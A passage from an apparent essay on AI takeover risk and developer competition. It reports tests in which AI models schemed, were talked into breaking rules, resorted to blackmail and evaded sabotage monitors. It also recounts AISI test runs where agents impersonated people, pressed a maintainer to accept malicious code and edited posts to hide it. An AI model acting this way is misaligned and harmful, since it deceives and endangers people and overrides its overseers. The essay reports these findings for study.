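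Averaged over the scenarios, the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate. But within each company, the models that reason at length before answering had both the highest and the lowest rates. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, while Claude Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed much more. Individual models also schemed unusually often or unusually rarely in particular scenarios.

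In a smaller test by OpenAI, the models shared some weaknesses but not others. Each model played a maths tutor told not to give away the full solution, and testers tried to persuade it to do so. All but one of the models were fooled by a calm request from someone posing as a fellow tutor who wanted to assess their teaching. But the two best performers, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, tended to fail on different requests. o3 more often gave in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a plea to help a blind student. Claude Sonnet 4 more often believed claims that the rules had changed during the conversation.

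Some differences clearly come from the developers' choices. When asked factual questions, such as a person's date of birth, without any way to look up the answers, the Claude models refused as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. These refusals have little to do with takeover, but they show that two companies with broadly similar technology can produce models that behave quite differently.

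### Blackmail in invented scenarios

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, also from 2025, tested behaviour closer to what matters for takeover. The researchers put models into fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, leak confidential documents or let an adversary die by blocking emergency medical help. Bowman and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 did these things about as often overall as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. GPT-4o's rate was similar to or slightly lower than that of Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

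The researchers had to modify the scenarios for OpenAI's two reasoning models, so those results are not comparable with the rest. In the modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Models that did not blackmail anyone often misbehaved in some other way, so these rates do not show that o4-mini is nine times better aligned. Bowman and colleagues treat the scenarios as proof that all these models will do such things in some circumstances, and advise against using them to rank the models.

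Both companies' models sometimes resort to blackmail, which is some evidence of a common cause. Both learned from human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail, and both companies train models to complete tasks. But the design of the tests probably exaggerates the resemblance. Researchers look for situations in which models misbehave and discard those in which they don't. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew Claude had, and OpenAI developed almost all its scheming scenarios using its own smaller reasoning models. When a scenario built for one company's models also leads another's to misbehave, the models may share a flaw, or the scenario may just make misbehavior very tempting.

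The tests also put the non-Claude models at a disadvantage. Bowman and colleagues used software they had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of sabotage, Claude models were much better at completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, mostly because they used the tools more successfully. Failing at sabotage because of trouble with the tools doesn't make a model better aligned.

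### AISI's 122 runs

A more recent comparison is in *Incident Report* (August 2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given seven models the same kind of challenge, to break into a simulated computer network and find, for example, a protected piece of data. The testers left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

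In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
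| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, but it concluded that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

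The table is weaker evidence that developers' systems differ than it first appears, because the runs were not independent. If they had been, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such behaviour, at least nine of the ten bad runs would come from Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The true difference between the two models could be much smaller than the table suggests, or larger.

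The clean record of the other five models is also hard to interpret. They averaged fewer than nine runs each. If all five were as prone to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to be, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs. Some may also have behaved well only because they could not impersonate several people at once.

Faults in the test also contributed. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads. These faults don't explain everything, since some agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. But an apparently impossible task might have led any model to go out of bounds, so the test may account for part of the flaw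 that the two companies' models seem to share.

The same problem affects other incidents from 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently revealed that agents in tests had broken out of their sandboxes, or sealed test environments, and done harmful things on the open internet to achieve their objectives. AISI's agents didn't need to break out because the testers had given them internet access. Similar incidents at rival companies could mean that similar training makes models put the task above the rules, or that testers everywhere were slow to adapt to more capable models. In a statement included in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular, a company that runs such tests, called for more carefully controlled testing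 environments. If one testing company serves several developers, a single mistake in its set-up could cause incidents at all of them.

### From misbehaviour in tests to takeover

Taken at face value, the comparisons suggest that alignment is moderately correlated across developers. Models from different companies share many faults, but to different degrees, and two models from one company can differ more than models from rival companies do. This last finding is evidence against assuming that a developer's models will be either all aligned or all misaligned. If it still holds for much more capable systems, one company could have both aligned and misaligned systems, even when the companies are alike on average.

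But most of what these tests measure isn't the kind of misalignment that leads to takeover. A model that flatters its user or explains how to make a bomb is doing what somebody asked, and gains no power for itself. AISI's agents came closer when they acquired false identities and tried to control other people's software. Even so, they were trying to solve the puzzle they were given, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI could not establish when they understood that their targets were real. These runs were too short and narrow to show whether an agent that cheats to finish a task also wants lasting power over people.

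Misbehaviour in a test also does not translate directly into danger outside it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models that Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by those models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the assessment. The low risk estimate is compatible with the blackmail results, because a model that does something terrible in a carefully built scenario may rarely meet such a situation in ordinary use, or may lack the ability to do much harm if it does.

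Good behaviour is just as hard to generalise from. Suppose that aligned systems always pass a safety test, and that 60% of misaligned ones pass as well. If a system had a 50% chance of being aligned beforehand, passing raises this only to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60) = 62.5%.

If five developers have an 80% chance of a shared outcome, one developer's system passing the test raises the chance that the other four systems are all aligned from 41% to 51%. If we could observe directly that the first system was aligned, that chance would be 81%.

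Testing all five systems may not make us more confident than testing one. Suppose we are sure that the five are either all aligned or all misaligned, and all of them pass. If misaligned systems pass or fail independently, there is only an 8% chance that all five would pass, and we can be 93% confident that the systems are aligned. But developers who train their models in similar ways may also produce models that fool the same tests. If one misaligned system's pass guarantees that the other four would pass too, our confidence stays at 62.5%, where it was after the first test.

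## How does the number of competing developers change the odds?

More developers can increase the risk even if each one is as competent as before. Carlsmith gives two reasons. The more people who can deploy an APS system, the more likely at least one of them will be careless. And if making a system aligned takes a lot of time or money, developers who skip that work can grow faster than the rest, who may then cut precautions to keep up.

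### More chances for a mistake

Carlsmith compares the first problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions. When nobody knows what an object is worth, the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated it most. Similarly, the developer that releases a dangerous system is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. Suppose several developers, none of them in a hurry or unusually reckless, have systems that are too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its system is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

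A developer also keeps the profit from a release, while everyone shares the danger, much as everyone shares the effects of a factory's carbon emissions. Carlsmith notes that developers, unlike polluters, would themselves be among the victims of a takeover. That should make them more careful, but one release may add only a little to the total risk, and people have knowingly risked their lives for military victory, glory and even scientific discovery.

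It is hard to say how many developers affect the odds of takeover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes will never have the computing power to build an APS system, so 72 is probably far too high. But counting only a handful of leading companies would be too low if others can later copy what they did.

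### When careless developers grow faster

Carlsmith describes two ways careful developers might respond when a careless rival pulls ahead. They might lower their own standards, perhaps telling themselves that their system is still safer than the one their rival is about to release. The rival then has to take even more risk to stay in front, which puts more pressure on the careful developers to lower their standards again. Or they might keep their standards, in which case the most powerful systems could gradually end up with the least careful developers.

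How quickly power would shift to reckless developers depends on the size of the alignment tax. Suppose a reckless developer starts with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and careful developers have the rest. If the reckless one expands by 80% a year and the others by 50%, it will match the others combined in about twelve years. If it expands by 150% a year instead, it will match them in a little over four. A modest tax therefore gives governments and rivals time to react, unless AI systems speed up their own development so much that a small advantage becomes a large one within months.

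The drift could also go the other way. Carlsmith points out that socially responsible developers may have more money and talent, and that failures are expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. But the game had no regulators, lawyers or worried customers, which might stop a company from behaving the same way.

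### Why drug companies are a useful comparison

The pharmaceutical industry has many competitors and large rewards for being first, but Carlsmith observes that safety there has not collapsed. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have set a high enough minimum standard. A company can't gain much by skipping a trial if the regulator will then reject its drug. He concludes that whether competition erodes safety in AI is an empirical question, which abstract models of races can't settle.

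The comparison is encouraging, but some of these protections would transfer to AI better than others. Liability works only if courts still exist after the accident, and even then a company can't pay more than it has. Approval before release avoids that problem, but it depends on tests that work, and a deceptive AI system, unlike a drug, might behave better because it is being tested.

The rules for AI would also have to be binding. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop. A drug company would have a much stronger reason to hurry if it faced only a voluntary audit.

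### Ten developers and three rules

Suppose ten equally powerful developers each have a 10% chance of building a misaligned system, and that these chances are independent. The risk of takeover depends on what it takes for misaligned systems to win. Consider three possible rules:

- **Any one is enough.** A single misaligned system can take over, whatever the others do. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.
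- **Only the front-runner counts.** The developer that gets there first decides the outcome. Its system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, so the risk is 10%.
- **Misaligned systems need most of the power.** At least six of the ten would have to be misaligned, and the chance of that is about 0.015%.

The same assumptions about the developers therefore give risks that differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Adding developers makes things much worse under one rule and much better under another:

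| Number of developers | Any one is enough | Only the front-runner counts | Most of the power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% | less than 0.0001% |

One misaligned system would be enough for a takeover if attack were much easier than defence and the damage were irreversible. For example, it might release an engineered pathogen, or copy itself to more computers than anyone could search, before other systems had time to respond. If a takeover needed a year of visible preparation, one system would probably not be enough, because others could intervene.

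The leading developer would decide the outcome if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps because its AI improved itself very quickly or it controlled the supply of advanced chips. It would also have to use that advantage to stop the others, since a misaligned system that arrived a year later might still be dangerous. If rivals could catch up within a few months, there would be no good reason to consider only the leading developer when estimating the odds of takeover.

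To take over, misaligned systems would need most of the power if four conditions were met: influence roughly followed resources such as computing power, money and factories; defending was no harder than attacking; aligned systems worked against the misaligned ones; and a misaligned minority could not increase its share. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption describes a similar world.

There are plenty of possibilities in between. If any two misaligned systems out of the ten were enough, the risk would be 26%, and if it took three it would be 7%. Someone unsure which rule applies can also average them. With, say, a 20% chance that any one is enough, a 50% chance that only the front-runner counts and a 30% chance that misaligned systems need most of the power, the estimate is

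0.20 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.18.

Most of the 18% comes from the possibility that one system is enough, even though that rule got the smallest weight.

All these figures rely on the developers being independent. If they all copied one method, so that their systems were certain to turn out the same, the risk would be 10% under every rule. The figures also rely on the developers being alike. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 5% chance of failure and one reckless developer has a 55% chance, which still averages 10%. If the reckless developer saves enough time to finish first in half of all races, the front-runner's system has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If it grows until it has more than half the total power, the risk under the majority rule rises to 55%, because its system alone then decides the outcome, however many other developers there are.

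### How much safety would a team give up to win?

The ten-developer example fixes each developer's risk at 10%, but competition could change that figure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how much safety competing teams would sacrifice.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so when µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. The first AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is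 as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the cost:

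se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that fraction is more than 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win in the first place, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In the first of these cases weak teams take the most risk. In the second, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, because it can afford precautions only if they don't let the runner-up overtake it. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

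| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all usually raise the risk in this model. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (high µ), extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

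The model has no mixed worlds, because only the winner's safety matters. According to a footnote, a team that gets a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions counts as the winner. The losers' systems can neither cause a disaster nor prevent one. The model therefore follows the front-runner rule, under which the number of developers made no difference in the ten-developer example. Here the number matters only because competition makes the eventual winner less careful.

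### Models in which the losers do not add to the danger

Several later models also leave out harm caused by the losers. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams repeatedly choose whether to follow safety precautions, and the chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winning team skipped them. Both teams can win at once, so both systems can contribute to the risk, but a losing team's system cannot. In the main version of an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores safety endangers only itself. That reasonably describes a product failure that ruins its maker, but not a takeover.

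*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with more opportunity to respond to each other. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The weaker firm's system doesn't add to this risk. It doesn't reduce the risk either, even when the leader has passed the safety threshold and the follower's system is still safe.

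Surprisingly, greater danger can lead the firms to hold back. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is not an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. This is a reason to doubt that competition always ends in a race to the bottom, but the result depends on firms recognising the danger and covers only two firms. Restraint may be harder to sustain among ten.

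Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to support the opposite conclusion, partly because the teams in its model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what their rivals do later.

### Models in which a loser can cause the disaster

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) first assumes that only the winner's safety matters, then relaxes that assumption. The paper adds luck to the race, so the team with the best score doesn't always win. When luck matters enough, the race is safer if two rival states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, partly because a state that knows it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety.

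The race to build long-range nuclear missiles illustrates the danger of not knowing how far along a rival is. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

In an extension of the model, both states test the technology, so the loser's precautions matter too. Overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, and the more weight the loser has, the less safety both choose. This is because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but get only part of the weight in overall safety. If enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities, giving the loser equal weight halves the safety that each chooses, so a 40% risk of disaster would become a 70% risk.

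Averaging the systems' chances of being safe understates the danger if either system could cause a disaster by itself. If two systems each have a 30% chance of being safe, the average is 30%, but the chance that neither causes a disaster is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, assuming their failures are independent. A weighted average also implies that a very safe system makes up for a dangerous one, which would be true only if the safe system could reduce the damage.

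*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology and decide when to deploy it. Either can cause a disaster that harms both, but the loser no longer poses a danger once the other state has won. In the model, the state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. That state usually waits if the rivalry is moderate or if it isn't very capable. If the rivalry is intense and it is closer to the leader, it may gamble on an unsafe version. The risk falls if it catches up.

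A small safety improvement can also make a disaster more likely overall, because it can lead a state to deploy when it might otherwise have held back. In one illustration, both states always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt, but the state that is behind can hold back if the risk is slightly higher.

One way to reduce the number of dangerous competitors is to offer some of them benefits for not competing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, whether this pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

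Gan's model comes closest to the rule that any one misaligned system is enough. Any company, whether ahead or behind, can cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of them all. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. To isolate the effect of competition, Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so that adding companies would not change the total risk if they all kept the same pace. But they speed up as rivals are added, because each company has more competitors to beat and is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger.

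| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The risk stops rising after four companies only because they can't spend more than 95% of their computing power this way. These figures are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. If each new company instead brings its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five companies.

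Gan also describes an arrangement that would remove the pressure to race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would choose the slower pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish some findings late or keep them secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

Aligned systems might be able to contain or repair a disaster, but this possible benefit of having more developers is missing from the models built by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford, Fudenberg, Gan and their co-authors, in which any disaster harms everyone. With that benefit, many developers might be safer than one even if competition made each of them much less careful. Suppose that racing raises the risk of misalignment from 10% for a single developer to 30% for each of ten, and that the ten succeed or fail independently.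 The risk of takeover then falls from 10% to 4.7% if misaligned systems need most of the power to take over, but rises to 97% if one misaligned system is enough.

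## Does it lower the risk if careful developers stay at the frontier?

Some of the companies that warn about losing control of AI are also building the most capable systems. They defend this partly by arguing that other developers pose most of the danger, and that a careful company can do more about it from the front than from the sidelines. The argument has three premises:

- Less careful developers will build powerful AI systems whatever the careful ones do.
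- Aligned systems of similar strength can limit the harm from misaligned ones.
- A careful developer that falls behind will have no aligned systems of that strength, and little influence over how others build theirs.

If all of these are true, careful developers should stay at the frontier, among the few organisations with the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has tried to find a middle way by getting companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

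### What staying might cost

A careful developer that stays in the race gives its rivals a reason to hurry, as in the formal models where extra competitors make everyone less cautious. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's example leads other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the copying doesn't make up for the racing, because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

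Amodei has some evidence that good practices spread. He asks people who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But as Mowshowitz points out, a company can also set an example from second place. A developer slightly behind the leader still has capable models to study, and it puts less pressure on other developers. The three premises therefore support staying near the frontier more than pushing it forward.

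A careful developer may also be wrong about whether its own systems are aligned. Anthropic built the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. A careful developer's work can also help the rivals it fears, because thieves may copy a model or competitors may learn how it was trained. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

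Finally, rivals can reason the same way. Suppose each of five developers believes that its own system has a 5% chance of being misaligned and that each of the others has a 30% chance. All five then have a reason to stay at the frontier, but at most one of them can be right about the risks.

### Which probabilities decide the matter

Take one careful developer that is deciding whether to stay at the frontier, and treat its rivals as a group. If it leaves, the chance of takeover is

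p₀ × b,

where p₀ is the chance that the rivals' systems are misaligned and b is the chance that they then take over without any careful developer's system to oppose them. If it stays, the chance is

(1 − q) × p₁ × a + q × c.

Here q is the chance that the careful developer's own system is misaligned, and c is the chance of takeover if it is. The chance that the rivals' systems are misaligned is now p₁, which may be higher than p₀ because the rivals are hurrying. If those systems are misaligned, the chance that they take over is now a, which should be lower than b if an aligned system can help stop them.

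Suppose, for illustration, that the rivals have a 30% chance of building misaligned systems if they are left alone and 36% if the careful developer stays. Misaligned rivals take over half the time if nobody opposes them. The careful developer's own system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, which leads to takeover 60% of the time. Leaving then gives a 15% risk of takeover, and staying gives

0.95 × 0.36 × a + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.342a + 0.03.

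Staying at the frontier lowers the risk only if the aligned system can reduce the rivals' chance of success from 50% to below 35%. If it reduces that chance to 20%, the total risk falls to 10%. If it reduces it only to 45%, the total risk rises to 18%, so leaving would be safer.

The table shows how low a has to be under other assumptions.

| Chance that the careful developer's system is misaligned | Rivals' risk stays at 30% | Rivals' risk rises to 36% | Rivals' risk rises to 45% |
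|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | below 47% | below 39% | below 31% |
| 5% | below 42% | below 35% | below 28% |
| 10% | below 33% | below 28% | below 22% |
| 20% | below 13% | below 10% | below 8% |

On these figures, if the careful developer's own risk reaches 25%, staying at the frontier cannot lower the overall risk, however well an aligned system would defend people. This is because the developer's system would add as much risk as the rivals posed without it.

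How far *a* falls presumably depends on how much computing power, money and access the aligned system has. A small developer might add to the pressure on its rivals without gaining enough power to restrain their systems. A large one could do more good, but its rivals would also find it harder to ignore.

The answer also depends on what it takes for a misaligned system to win. If a single one can take over whatever the others do, an aligned system offers no protection and staying only adds risk. If the first developer to finish decides the outcome, the careful developer's presence helps only if it has a good enough chance of finishing first. With the same 5%, 30% and 36% risks of misalignment, it needs about a one-in-five chance, or 37.5% if competition raises the careful developer's own risk to 20%.

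All these figures assume that the careful developer and its rivals succeed or fail independently. If their outcomes are strongly correlated, an aligned system will rarely face misaligned ones, so staying at the frontier brings less benefit. The careful developer's own mistakes also add less risk, since its rivals would probably have made them anyway. Staying would then change the risk mainly by changing the speed of the race.

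### Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, used to make a simpler promise. As late as Version 2.2 (2025), the company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

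Anthropic changed its approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. It now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more responsible ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

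An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
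| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the difficult case, in which a competitor is close and cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. This is the case where the argument for staying at the frontier applies. Anthropic is also not committed to delay when it is uncertain about competitors, because its commitments require clear or strong evidence about them. It admits that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

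The policy does make this reasoning easier to inspect. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other developers' systems already pose a high risk, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve the decision. These rules make it harder to use a rival's recklessness as an easy excuse, but the people making the judgment still work for or oversee the company that would fall behind if it stopped.

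People disagreed about how much had changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the day of the release, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought the earlier policy had clearly been unconditional, so the change was "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than break them silently later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

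### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has a narrower rule that lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause.

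The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's limits a race to the bottom. Suppose two developers follow this rule and the first lowers its safeguards. The second may then lower its own to just above the first's, but the first can't use this to justify going lower still, because the second's safeguards are still stronger. The rule works less well if a third developer has no such rule, because the other two could then lower their safeguards to just above the third's.

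Judging each relaxation of safeguards separately can also understate their combined effect. Suppose one reckless developer has a 30% chance of building a misaligned system and nine careful ones have a 2% chance each. The chance that at least one of the ten systems is misaligned is 42%. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 4%, the total rises by only about one percentage point, which that developer might not consider meaningful. If all nine do so, the total rises by about ten points.

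OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has acted, while Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. Both companies treat the risk that others have already created as a reason to accept more risk from their own models. OpenAI may revise its clause, because it began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The same report puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. This is an example of an alignment tax, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable.

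### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading developers began to slow down, at least in part. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing internal training or holding back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. It also said that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

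On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. He wrote that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

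This bears on the premise that rivals will go on regardless. Developers had treated their rivals' pace as fixed, but some of those rivals were apparently waiting for someone else to suggest slowing down. Still, endorsing a slowdown is easy. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list several obstacles to an actual slowdown, including the profits at stake, competition with China and opposition from President Trump. They also note that the companies could in theory have slowed down on their own at any time.

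Anthropic then did so, to a limited extent. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Nobody at the company could use a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable during the 14 days after its training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

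Anthropic probably could have continued under the February policy, because its rivals were close behind and it would have been hard to show that all of them had strong protections. The delay suggests that a company can sometimes be more cautious than its written commitments require. But it is weak evidence about a longer pause. According to UA.News, smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. The fuller Chinese version of that article reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because a broker had also recommended the shares that day and they had joined a stock index.

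Other companies also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, meanwhile supported a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but a company can sincerely want common limits and still be unwilling to slow down before they exist.

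### Making everyone slow down

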